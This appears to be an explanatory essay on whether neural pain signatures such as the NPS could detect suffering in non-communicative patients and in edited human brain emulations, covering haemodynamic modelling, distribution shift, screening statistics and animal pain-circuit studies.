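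The conclusion that minimally conscious patients are more likely to feel pain is reasonable, but it assumes that activity throughout the matrix goes with pain, which the pain-free pair put in doubt. Pistoia and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much working cortex, or how many connections, a person needs to feel pain.

None of these experiments used a signature such as the NPS. Using one would raise a further problem, because many of these patients had lost a great deal of brain tissue. The patients tested by Markl and colleagues averaged 3.1 on a scale from 0 (no shrinkage) to 4 (very severe), and the researchers sometimes had to adjust the position of regions by hand. If software warped such a brain to fit a healthy template, many of the signature's weights could fall on the wrong tissue, or on fluid where tissue used to be.

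Researchers therefore cannot yet tell whether a response in these patients is a false alarm, or whether the absence of one is a miss. Markl and colleagues recommend that staff look for possible causes of pain and, if in doubt, treat patients as though they feel it.

A few patients can answer questions through mental imagery, so researchers could ask them whether a stimulus hurts and check a signature against their answers. But these patients can understand speech, remember instructions and control their thoughts, so their brains probably retain far more normal function than those of patients who can't answer. A signature that worked for them could still fail in other patients with the same diagnosis.

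## Reading a signature from an emulated brain

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so we can only reason about measuring pain in an emulation from the human evidence and from much cruder computer models. The simplest case is an unedited emulation. It would simulate neurons but perhaps not blood, and without blood there is no BOLD signal for a signature to weight. Researchers could compute the missing signal, train a new decoder on the simulated neurons, or check the emulation against scans of the person whose brain it copies.

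### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary model might also write "my back hurts" without containing anything that works like the brain's pain system, so there would be nothing for a pain signature to measure.

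One proposed minimum standard for an emulation includes a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical systems that adjust how neurons respond. Work on human brains is nowhere near meeting it. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to trace its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Experts had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

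Research on flies is much more advanced. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the first complete map of the connections in an adult male fly's central nervous system, including the brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, which walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

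Some people called this an uploaded fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. Even random signals might have produced something that looked like a fly's behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the real test is whether the model's internal activity matches a living fly's. Researchers need recordings and wiring from the same animal to run that test. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a preliminary dataset with both for a larval zebrafish.

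The newest human project will collect brain scans instead of wiring diagrams. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers plan to scan roughly 100 people for about 14,000 hours in total over five years and train an AI model on the scans. If the model learned to predict fMRI scans, researchers could compute a signature score directly from its predictions, but the score would be a forecast of what a person's scan would show. Such a model would probably be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

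### Computing a scan from simulated neurons

To apply the NPS to an emulation, researchers would first have to supply it with sensory input. In the fly project, the team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activated the simulated sensory neurons. For a human emulation, researchers would have to make similar choices about how 47°C on the forearm translates into signals from the skin. They could then adjust the simulated heat until the emulation gave the ratings they wanted, as Wager and colleagues did with their volunteers.

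Next, they would divide the simulated brain into voxels, add up the neural activity in each, and convert it into a BOLD signal with a haemodynamic model, a set of equations that link neural activity to blood flow and oxygen. The usual choice is the balloon model, which treats the small veins as a balloon that swells when more blood flows in and slowly shrinks afterwards. *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy* credits Buxton and colleagues with the original version, which took blood flow as its input. Friston and colleagues then added equations that calculate blood flow from neural activity.

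The model follows four quantities in each voxel:

- s, the signal that tells blood vessels to widen
- f, the flow of blood into the voxel
- v, the volume of blood in its veins
- q, the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin, the oxygen-poor form of the blood's oxygen carrier, which weakens the scanner's signal

At rest, s is 0 and the others are 1. If z is the neural activity above its resting level, the quantities change as follows:

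change in s per second = z − κs − γ(f − 1)

change in f per second = s

change in v per second = [f − v^(1/α)] / τ

change in q per second = [f × E/ρ − v^(1/α) × q/v] / τ

Activity raises s, which speeds up the flow, and the two negative terms in the first equation bring the flow back to normal. Volume grows when more blood enters than leaves. E is the share of oxygen that the tissue takes from the blood, equal to 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f), so it falls as the flow rises. Deoxyhaemoglobin increases as the tissue takes up oxygen and decreases as blood leaves. The BOLD signal, as a fraction of its resting level, then changes by

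V₀ × [7ρ(1 − q) + 2(1 − q/v) + (2ρ − 0.2)(1 − v)]

where V₀ is the share of the voxel that blood fills at rest. *Bridging functional and anatomical neural connectivity through cluster synchronization* uses standard values for the constants: κ = 0.65, γ = 0.41, τ = 0.98 seconds, α = 0.32, ρ = 0.34 and V₀ = 0.02. With these values, blood flow peaks about two seconds after a brief burst of activity.

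If activity rises to z = 0.205 and stays there, blood flow settles at 1 + 0.205/0.41 = 1.5 times its normal level. Blood volume rises by 14%, the share of oxygen taken from the blood drops from 34% to 24%, and deoxyhaemoglobin falls by 19%. The BOLD signal settles at 1.9% above baseline. Doubling the activity doubles the extra flow but raises the signal to only 3.0% above baseline.

Researchers could then align the simulated brain with the standard template and calculate the NPS score as they would for a person.

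The arithmetic is easy, but the model leaves several choices open, including what to count as neural activity. Some researchers use how often neurons fire, while *A Sensitivity Analysis of fMRI Balloon Model* describes the assumption that blood flow rises in proportion to synaptic activity, the signals neurons exchange. Firing and synaptic activity usually rise and fall together, but strong inhibition makes the neurons in a voxel fire less while they receive more signals. The computed BOLD signal would then drop if activity is measured by firing and rise if it is measured by synaptic signals, so the choice could determine whether the voxel raises or lowers the pain score.

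The scale is also a choice, because nothing in the simulated neurons determines how many spikes per second correspond to z = 0.205. V₀ multiplies the whole result, so setting it to 0.01 instead of 0.02 would halve every score and make a fixed cut-off such as 1.40 meaningless. A forced-choice test would still work, because it compares two states of the same emulation computed with the same settings.

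Even a forced-choice test could fail if the model's blood vessels were too uniform, because the human weights partly reflect real vessels. For example, a voxel next to a large vein may give an unusually strong signal and so have a small weight. If researchers used the same blood-vessel constants for every voxel, the weight would still be small but the signal would no longer be strong. Heart rate and breathing also affect real BOLD signals and may change when something hurts. If the NPS relies partly on these effects, they would be missing from an emulation without a body.

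Even if the balloon model fit real scans well, its settings could still be wrong. *Biophysical Modeling of the fMRI signals* notes that the model can fit a remarkable variety of data with few parameters, but that their physical meaning isn't straightforward. *Geometric constraints on human brain function* calls the model a simple approximation and uses it mainly to make its results comparable with those of other studies.

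### A simulated brain that "rated" pictures

Lu, Du and colleagues have come closest to this procedure, in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). They scanned one of the paper's authors and built a model with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They based the number of neurons in each voxel on its volume of grey matter, and the probability that two voxels were connected on diffusion MRI. The model is a simulation, not an emulation, because its wiring is statistical and it cannot learn. It also averages at most about 1,000 connections per neuron, whereas real neurons can have 10,000.

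The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second. At that speed, simulating the 48 ten-second stimuli given to each NPS volunteer would take 9 to 16 hours, not counting the rests.

Lu and colleagues computed BOLD signals with the balloon model and adjusted synapse strengths until the signals followed the author's real ones at rest. They then used scans taken while the author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one felt. They worked out what input to the simulated primary visual cortex would reproduce the real signal there, fed in that input instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The table shows how closely the computed signals followed the real ones.

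| Signals compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole brain at rest, after fitting | 0.93 |
| Primary visual cortex during pictures, after fitting | 0.98 |
| Whole brain during pictures | 0.53 |
| Cerebellum during pictures | 0.79 |
| Subcortex during pictures | 0.37 |
| Brainstem during pictures | 0.35 |

The two highest figures are the least informative, because the researchers had tuned the model to match those signals. The match was worst in the brainstem and subcortex. A poor match there would be a serious problem for a pain signature, since signals of harm reach the cortex through these areas and the NPS gives positive weight to the thalamus.

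Lu and colleagues trained a decoder on the author's real scans and ratings, then applied it to the computed scans. The decoder's predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. With 30 pictures, the 95% confidence interval should run from about 0.27 to 0.77, although the paper gives a narrower one.

This is the only test described here of a human-trained decoder on a simulated brain. The result seems encouraging but limited, because the decoder apparently learned from real scans of the same 30 trials, and the simulation received the real visual signal from each. If the decoder had learned chance features of that signal on particular trials, the computed scans would have contained them too. A fairer test would use new pictures and give the simulated brain only the images.

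### Training a decoder on the emulation itself

Researchers could avoid blood altogether by repeating the original NPS experiment inside the emulation, with recordings of its neurons in place of scans.

The new decoder could use information that fMRI misses, such as the fast rhythms in the insula during painful heat, if the emulation was detailed enough to reproduce them. Firing rates also have a true zero, unlike the BOLD signal, so researchers would not necessarily lose the signal of constant misery when they subtracted a baseline. They would still need recordings of the emulation in a better mood to learn which activity accompanies misery.

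One emulation could provide thousands of trials, so having only one subject would matter less than it does in studies of people. Researchers could also save the emulation's state and compare two runs from it, one with warmth and one with painful heat. Everything before the stimulus would be identical, so differences in mood or attention could not explain the result. To make the decoder work in other moods, researchers would have to start from many different saved states, because repeating the same run adds no information.

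However, a decoder with access to every neuron could rely on the ones that choose the emulation's rating and prepare to say it. Their activity predicts the rating almost perfectly, so the algorithm that trains the decoder would give them large weights. The decoder would then be reading the emulation's self-report just before it speaks. Researchers could make this less likely by using only activity from before the emulation knew it would have to give a rating, or by changing how it had to answer from trial to trial.

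Training would also hurt the emulation thousands of times, if it can be hurt. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Anders Sandberg, an emulation researcher, saying that someone could destroy an emulation and restore it from a backup, without any memories formed since the backup. Researchers could erase its memory of each painful trial this way. But like the anaesthetised patients, the emulation could still have felt pain that it didn't remember.

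### Comparing the emulation with the person

Researchers could use real scans of the original person to test whether the emulation responds as that person did. They would have to take these scans before mapping the brain's synapses, because current mapping methods destroy the brain. During the scans, they would record the person's brain activity and ratings for warmth, painful heat and other experiences, including equally intense touch. They would then give the emulation the same stimuli and compare its computed scans and ratings with the person's.

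Researchers could use some of the scans to adjust the balloon model to the person's blood vessels. For example, they might fit its constants to responses to flashing patterns and then test the emulation on responses to heat. The test scans must not be used for fitting, or a high correlation would mean as little as the 0.93 correlation that Lu and colleagues found at rest.

Even a perfect emulation would not match the person's scans perfectly, because real scans are noisy. Suppose two scans of the person during the same stimulus correlate at 0.6. If the noise is random, a noise-free computed scan could correlate with either of them at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. Researchers should therefore judge the emulation against the limit set by how well the person's scans match each other.

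A close match would be evidence that the emulation's pain system works normally at the scale of a voxel, but weaker evidence about its neurons. Lu and colleagues tuned their model with 200 million neurons and found that much larger versions produced highly consistent BOLD signals. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) fitted a related model with only 9.45 million. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly criticize the Blue Brain Project, a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, because different settings for neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. The balloon model makes this worse by smoothing activity over several seconds, which could hide errors in a simulated brain much as the virtual fly's body may have hidden errors in its movements.

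Scans alone would therefore be a poor check on an emulation. Electrode recordings would be better, but surgeons implant electrodes in only a few areas of a few patients' brains. Researchers could also compare how the person and the emulation respond to a drug such as remifentanil, if the emulation includes the receptors the drug acts on.

### What full access can't settle

Researchers can seldom test in people whether a group of neurons helps to produce pain. In a copy of an emulated brain, they could silence or activate any group of neurons and see whether the copy's pain ratings changed and whether it still pulled away from the stimulus and later avoided it. They could undo the change and repeat the test from the same saved state. The results would be much better evidence of whether the neurons help to produce pain than a correlation between their activity and pain ratings.

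But each of these results would still depend on a report, or on some behaviour whose meaning researchers had learned from people who could report. If silencing some neurons lowered the ratings, researchers would have to ask whether the emulation felt less pain or had become less able to describe it. They would have good reason to trust an unedited emulation's reports, because the circuits behind them are copies of a person's. If the emulation feels anything and the copy is accurate, it should describe its pain about as well as that person did. Researchers could ask it how it felt, and the decoder would be useful mainly as a record of how feelings and brain activity normally go together in that brain.

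The larger uncertainty is whether the emulation feels anything at all. Some philosophers think that experience depends on what a brain's parts do, not on what they are made of. In one argument for this view, the neurons of a person with a headache are replaced one by one with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person would keep complaining of the headache throughout, and it is hard to believe that the pain would fade without their noticing. Others think that experience depends on the biology itself, so simulating a brain would not produce pain, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet.

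We can't use a signature to decide between these views. If the emulation reproduces the brain's workings, its neurons, its ratings and the accuracy of any decoder trained on them will be the same whether or not it feels anything. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses a critic of emulation who makes the related point that if two creatures could behave in exactly the same way while only one was conscious, we know very little about which things are conscious.

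To act despite this uncertainty, Sandberg (2014) suggests in *Ethics of brain emulations* that we assume an emulation could have any mental property the original had, and judge our treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. In a later talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one, and argues for caution because we can't know.

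A signature could still be useful to someone who accepts this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that emulations feel anything, and that a high score would mean an 80% chance of pain in an emulation that does. The chance that a high-scoring emulation is in pain is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so we should act if we use the same 10% threshold as for patients who can't report their pain. If we thought there was only a 10% chance that emulations feel anything, the result would be 8%, which is below the threshold. Sandberg advises proceeding as though the emulation can feel, so that the decision doesn't depend on this estimate.

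The decision would also depend on who ran the test. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting conscious emulations is more a matter of designing good institutions than of individual ethics. An emulation's owner may profit from its work and could also choose what counts as neural activity, the value of V₀ and the cut-off for pain. An outside body would need to set these before anyone saw the scores.

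## What editing an emulation's circuits does to the measure

Fixing the cut-off in advance would stop an owner from adjusting it to suit the result, but the signature could still mismeasure distress if the owner edited the emulation. Nobody has edited a human brain emulation, so we can only reason about the effects from statistics and experiments that changed pain circuits in animals.

### When activity changes and when its meaning changes

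A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is applied to. Let x be a pattern of brain activity and y what someone feels. P(x) describes how often each pattern occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each feeling is, given the pattern. Researchers train a signature to estimate P(y | x), using ratings as a stand-in for feelings.

A covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photos and then tested on cartoons. The images look different, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. A concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same pattern goes with a different feeling. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which tests software that tracks what students know, suggests that concept shift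 is perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what such a model is meant to learn.

Signatures can also be wrong after a covariate shift. In the earlier example with three regions, painful heat scored 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.90. An edit that tripled the activity in every region would raise this to 5.70. If nobody in the training data had such strong activity, the weights might be badly wrong at that level, since pain could level off at much lower activity. Ratings from ordinary people with equally strong activity would correct the error. After a concept shift, more data from ordinary people would not help, because the right weights for the edited brain differ from the right weights for theirs.

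Suppose an edit silences the second region while the other two respond as before. The score falls to 0.90 + 0 + 0.40 = 1.30, which is below the cut-off of 1.40, so the test classifies painful heat as painless.

Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on what the second region does. In ordinary people, low activity there is evidence of less pain. If the region helps produce pain, this is still true after the edit, and the score should fall, because the edit has changed the region's activity but not how that activity relates to pain. But if the region only responds to pain, as pupil size does, the edit has changed that relation too. The region now stays inactive however much pain the copy is in, so its inactivity is no longer evidence of how much pain there is.

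The score is 1.30 either way. Checking each region separately doesn't help, because the regions contribute 0.90, 0 and 0.40 in both cases. A forced-choice test doesn't help either. Warmth now scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.68, which is below heat's 1.30, so heat counts as the more painful state on this test even if the edit has abolished pain completely.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that detecting a concept shift requires labelled data, meaning cases for which we already know the right answer. In its example, the relation between two inputs and the outcome changes while the inputs' distribution stays exactly the same, so the change cannot be detected from the inputs or from how a fixed model uses them. For an emulation, the labels would be its own reports, which the edit may have made unreliable.

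A concept shift can also move the point at which something starts to hurt. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses a moved threshold as its example of a concept shift. If an edit made harmless warmth painful without changing activity in the three regions, warmth would still score 0.98 and the test would classify it as painless. The right cut-off would now be lower, but we could not learn this from the scores.

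Some edits would produce patterns that never occur in ordinary people, so there would be no earlier relation between pattern and feeling to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a definition of change in such a relation that covers these cases. It pairs each new input with similar old ones using optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible, and then compares the outcomes within each pair. The definition makes the comparison precise, but to use it we would still have to know what the edited copy feels.

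### Different edits, different errors

The table shows several edits to the same three regions. Each edit is assumed to leave the copy's pain unchanged, so any wrong reading is attributed to the signature.

| Edit | Painful heat | Warmth | Result with a cut-off of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.98 | Correct |
| Silence the second region | 1.30 | 0.68 | Misses pain |
| Halve activity everywhere | 0.95 | 0.49 | Misses pain |
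| Raise activity everywhere by half | 2.85 | 1.47 | Also flags warmth |
| Move the second region's function to a voxel with a weight of −0.3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | Misses pain |
| Cut the route from pain to report | 1.90 | 0.98 | Correct, but the copy denies pain |
| Add a new kind of distress outside the three regions | 1.90 | 0.98 | Misses the new distress during warmth |

Halving or raising a circuit's activity changes its gain, the size of its response to a given input. An owner might raise the gain to make a copy more alert. The owner would know the exact factor and could divide the score by it, but this correction is right only if the copy's feelings have stayed the same. If stronger activity in these circuits makes heat hurt more, dividing by the factor hides a real increase in pain.

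Engineers might move a function if they found a more efficient way to run it. The copy could then feel exactly what it felt before, while the signature would still be calculated from activity in the old location. This kind of edit is the easiest to correct for, because the engineers know where the function went and can move the signature's weight there too. The correction works only if they moved the whole function and nothing else. If the old region had two functions and they moved one, they would have to divide its weight between the two places, and they could not work out the split from the original training data.

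If an edit leaves an emulation in pain but unable to report it, the signature may be our only warning, because its score stays high while the emulation says it feels fine. But the denial could also be true. The two people born unable to feel pain had normal-looking activity in much of the "pain matrix" when researchers pricked them, and an edit might likewise remove the pain and leave the activity that normally precedes it. Knowing which circuits the engineers changed would help us decide. The denial is suspect if they altered only circuits that put feelings into words, and more believable if they altered circuits thought to make pain unpleasant. However, circuits that learn will adjust to changes elsewhere, so the effects of an edit can spread well beyond the neurons the engineers changed.

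A new kind of distress is a bigger problem for the measure, because none of the signature's weights were fitted to it. For example, the copy whose owner has weakened its boredom and fatigue might be unable to want a rest while some other circuit still registers that it needs one. No volunteer in a scanner has been in that state. The formula would still produce a score, as it does for any pattern of activity, but the score would depend on how much the pattern happened to resemble the brain's response to burning heat or an unpleasant photograph.

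### Screening a thousand variants

An owner could make 1,000 edited variants of an emulation. Suppose that 100 of them are suffering, as in the earlier example with people. If the signature's sensitivity is still 85%, it misses 15 of the 100. If the edits reduce its sensitivity to 40% (a made-up figure), it misses 60.

The specificity hasn't changed, so the signature still flags 198 of the 900 variants that are not suffering. Of the 762 it doesn't flag, 7.9% are suffering, compared with 2.1% before. Since 10% of all variants are suffering, a negative result is now only weak evidence that a variant isn't suffering.

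The owner might want to know only how many variants are suffering, and not which ones. There is a standard correction for a test's known errors:

estimated share suffering = (share flagged − 0.22) / (0.85 − 0.22)

With the original sensitivity, the signature flags 283 variants and the formula gives the right answer, 10%. After the edits it flags 238, and the formula gives 2.9%. The owner would conclude that most of the suffering had gone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tests methods for estimating shares like this one and identifies no method designed to cope with concept shift.

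The damage grows if the owner deletes the flagged variants and copies the cleared ones. We would see a sensitivity of 40% if the edits had removed the marker in about 71 of the 100 sufferers, so that the signature flagged those 71 only as often as it flags variants that feel fine. The table shows the share of variants suffering after each round, assuming that copies inherit the original's condition and that the test's errors are random each time.

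| Stage | Marker intact in all sufferers | Marker missing in 71 of 100 sufferers |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| After two rounds | 0.4% | 7.5% |

Repeated screening nearly eliminates suffering when the marker is intact, but when most sufferers lack the marker, the share of emulations that suffer can never fall below about 7.4%, however many rounds the owner runs. After two rounds, the signature can't detect 98% of the remaining sufferers.

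So far the owner has only sorted existing variants. An owner who tried new edits and kept those that lowered the score would keep both edits that relieve distress and edits that hide it, with no way to tell them apart. If hiding edits were four times as common, they would make up four-fifths of those kept. They may well be more common, because in the example any change that takes 0.5 off the total is enough, whereas relieving pain requires changing whatever produces it. But suffering usually makes it harder to concentrate, so an owner who also selected for good work would remove some of the copies whose suffering is hidden. This would not help if the edits were meant to keep copies working well whatever they feel.

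### Pain circuits that researchers have edited

Researchers have already changed the circuits that make pain unpleasant in mice and rats. The animals can't report what they feel, so these experiments need a behaviour that can show whether an edit removed the unpleasantness or only a sign of it.

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice to record individual neurons in the basolateral amygdala. They exposed the mice to pinpricks, painful heat and cold, light touch, and several unpleasant but painless experiences, such as a bitter taste and a loud noise. About 24% of the active neurons belonged to a group that responded to painful stimuli. Some of these also responded to the other unpleasant experiences, but about 6% of all the neurons responded only to natural painful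 stimuli. The more active the group was, the more strongly the mice reacted.

That made the group's activity a good marker of pain, but it didn't show whether the group helped to produce the pain. The researchers therefore added an artificial receptor to the neurons that were active during pinpricks, so that they could silence those neurons with a drug. The mice still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away as often as before, but they spent less time attending to the paw and made fewer attempts to escape.

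Silencing the neurons in living mice parallels the three-region example. A measure based on the neurons' activity would have fallen regardless of what the mice felt, so Corder and colleagues needed evidence other than that activity. They put the mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Untreated mice quickly learned to avoid both ends. Mice with silenced neurons visited the ends more often and stayed longer.

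The researchers tested whether the mice had stopped avoiding the ends because they were generally less anxious or less motivated. Silencing the neurons didn't change behaviour in a raised maze, whose open arms anxious mice avoid, or weaken the preference for sugar water over plain water. The drug had no effect on pain behaviour in mice without the artificial receptor.

The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* accepts the conclusion that these neurons help turn nociception into an emotional response. This is the most natural reading, but the neurons might instead relay unpleasantness that arises elsewhere to the circuits that make a mouse act on it, in which case the silenced mice would still suffer but not act on it. The maze and sugar-water tests don't rule this out, because neither involves pain.

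The evidence from human cases is mixed. Corder and colleagues cite people with damage to the same part of the amygdala who could detect harmful stimuli but did not find them unpleasant. But Roger, who had no amygdala, still felt severe pain. His brain had decades to reorganise, while the mice had about an hour. The same edit might therefore remove an emulation's distress at first but not after the emulation has run for a long time.

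The researchers also injured a nerve in the leg of some mice, after which even a light touch made them try to escape. The response to light touch within the pain-related group of neurons rose by 291% in these mice, while in uninjured mice it fell by 38%. Because the injury had moved the pain threshold, a test that assumed light touch was harmless would have been wrong about the injured mice, but one based on the amygdala neurons could have tracked the change. When the neurons that responded to touch were silenced, the mice showed almost no preference between a cold chamber and a neutral one, but they still pulled their paws away as readily as before.

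### Relief that brings no reward

A study of rats shows that the independent check can itself be hard to interpret. In *Endogenous Opioid Activity in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Navratilova, Xie and colleagues (2015) used conditioned place preference to test whether the brain's own opioids are necessary for relief from pain. A rat with a surgical wound receives an inactive injection in one chamber and, four hours later, a painkilling treatment in another. The next day it can move freely. If it now spends more time in the treatment chamber, the treatment was probably rewarding.

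Numbing the leg with lidocaine made injured rats prefer the chamber where they were treated, but had no such effect in uninjured rats, which had no pain to relieve. Blocking opioid receptors in the front part of the anterior cingulate beforehand eliminated both this preference and the usual release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Numbing the leg still made the injured paw less sensitive to touch, so the treatment worked as measured by touch sensitivity but not by chamber preference.

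To check whether the rats had lost the ability to learn about rewards, Navratilova and colleagues destroyed the cingulate neurons that carry the main type of opioid receptor and gave the rats cocaine. The rats still learned to prefer the cocaine chamber, but no longer preferred the one where they had received a different painkiller, clonidine.

The researchers conclude that relief from the unpleasantness of pain requires opioid activity in the cingulate. But lidocaine stops signals from the wound before they reach the brain, so the rats may have stopped hurting without finding this rewarding, which would have given them no reason to prefer either chamber. The cocaine test doesn't rule this out, because reward from a drug and reward from relief could depend on different circuits. In fact, the researchers found that the rewarding effect of a high dose of morphine in uninjured rats did not depend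 on these receptors.

Changing the circuit in the other direction gave a matching result. After morphine was injected into the same part of the cingulate, injured rats preferred the place where they had received it, although their paws were no less sensitive. A decoder trained on paw withdrawal would have shown no benefit from the morphine.

The review *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* (Allichon, Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing activity at these receptors in the prefrontal cortex weakens the preference for places associated with non-opioid painkillers. Activating them there makes animals move around more, eat more and act more impulsively about food, according to the same review. An edit aimed at relief might therefore change several of the behaviours that researchers would use to check for that relief.

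Other edits don't separate the sensory and emotional sides of pain so neatly. In *Optogenetic Manipulations of Amygdala Neurons Modulate Spinal Nociceptive Processing and Behavior*, silencing certain amygdala pathways in animals with arthritis reduced their cries but not their withdrawal reflexes. Activating the same pathways in healthy animals increased both. An experimenter who had only activated the pathways would have wrongly expected silencing them to reduce the reflexes too.

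A single edit can also change both pain and mood. *The medial orbitofrontal cortex mediates neuropathic pain and anxiodepressive-like behaviors* reports that inhibiting neurons in a region low in the frontal lobes made nerve-injured mice less sensitive to touch and heat and reduced behaviour resembling anxiety and depression. The researchers needed separate tests for pain and mood, because a pain test alone would not have detected the change in mood.

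The effect of an edit can depend on where the animal is. Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025), in *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, studied mice that had become tolerant to an opioid painkiller in a place where they regularly received it. Silencing the anterior cingulate made the drug work there again, but didn't change how mice that had not received opioids responded to painful heat. Researchers who tested only drug-free mice might have concluded that the edit had no effect on pain. An edited emulation that passed its tests in a quiet virtual laboratory could likewise respond differently at work.

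### Introducing an edit gradually and undoing it

These experiments suggest ways to check an edited emulation, although nobody has tried them on one. Engineers could introduce an edit in small steps and measure the score, the copy's ratings and its behaviour after each. If they silenced the second region a tenth at a time, the score for painful heat would fall by 0.06 per step, to 1.42 after eight steps and 1.36 after nine, so the test would stop detecting pain at the ninth. If the copy rated the heat the same throughout, the region was probably just a marker, and the engineers could reduce its weight.

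Editing the circuits in steps and comparing the copy's pain ratings with its signature score after each one works well as long as the copy can still report accurately. If the ratings fell along with the score, the pain might be fading, or the copy might be losing its ability to notice or describe it. Smaller steps wouldn't show which was happening. They could even keep the copy from noticing the problem, because it would compare each step with the previous one and find hardly any difference. A better test would be to have the copy compare its present state with a clear memory of its original state, if the edit had spared that memory.

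Another check is to present stimuli whose effects we know, both before and after the edit. The copy could feel painful heat and warmth, look at flashing patterns and tap its fingers. If the response to every stimulus halved, the edit probably changed gain throughout the brain. If only the response to painful heat fell, the change was more specific. These controls are good at detecting a change in the measure, but we don't know how much 47°C hurts the edited brain, only how much it hurts an unedited one. Flashing patterns avoid this problem because they need not hurt, but a normal response in the visual cortex doesn't show that the insula still works normally.

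Engineers could also undo the edit and ask the copy how it had felt. This could reveal an edit that had blocked reports of pain, because the restored copy might remember pain it had been unable to describe. Reloading a backup from before the edit would erase that memory, so engineers would have to restore the edited circuits while keeping everything the copy had learned since. Brains store memories partly in the strength of connections between neurons, so if the edit changed those same connections, it may be impossible to undo it without also losing memories.

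A report of remembered pain would be strong evidence that something was wrong. A report of having felt fine would be much weaker evidence, because the edit could have kept the pain out of memory, as the anaesthetic may have done in the hand-squeezing experiment. Memories can also make an experience seem worse than it was. A restored copy might be horrified to remember working for 40 hours without a break, even though it felt content at the time. Undoing the edit during a painful stimulus would avoid relying on memory, but if the copy then said that it hurt, the pain might have begun only when its circuits returned to normal.

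### Comparing several markers

Researchers could combine the signature with other signs of distress, such as whether the copy avoids a stimulus or will give up something to make it stop. Suppose three markers are each as accurate as the NPS in the screening example, and their errors are independent. Flagging a copy when at least two markers are positive gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 88%, both higher than for any single marker.

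The combined test also remains useful if an edit disables one marker, so that the marker flags sufferers no more often than other copies. The test's sensitivity then falls to 78%, or to 34% if the edit disables two markers. The main risk is therefore a single edit that disables several markers together. Three decoders trained on the same ratings would probably fail together. A decoder, an avoidance test and a report have less in common, but all three could still depend on a single circuit that makes pain matter to the copy.

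A majority vote also assumes that the markers measure the same thing. In Corder's mice, the paw reflexes and the behaviour on the hot and cold track gave different results because a reflex doesn't depend on unpleasantness. Counting two more reflexes would have put the track behaviour in the minority, even though it was the better evidence.

Psychologists have a more formal way to check whether a measure works the same way in two groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. For markers of distress, a simple version of the model is

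marker = a + b × distress + random error

where each marker has its own a and b, and invariance means that these are the same in edited and unedited copies. Nobody can observe distress directly, but the model predicts how the markers should vary together:

covariance of two markers = b₁ × b₂ × variance of distress

Suppose an edit halves b (how much a marker changes per unit of distress) for one of three markers. That marker's covariance with each of the others halves, while the covariance between the other two stays the same, so researchers could see which marker had changed. If the edit halves b for all three, every covariance falls to a quarter of its old value. The same would happen if the markers still worked as before but the standard deviation of distress halved, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases by analyzing the markers alone.

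An edit that halves the sensitivity, b, of two of the three markers is more likely to mislead researchers. It produces the same covariances as if those two were working normally, the standard deviation of distress had halved, and the third marker had become twice as sensitive. Researchers who trusted the majority would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed only the third marker. To avoid this, they need at least one marker that they have independent reason to think the edit didn't affect.

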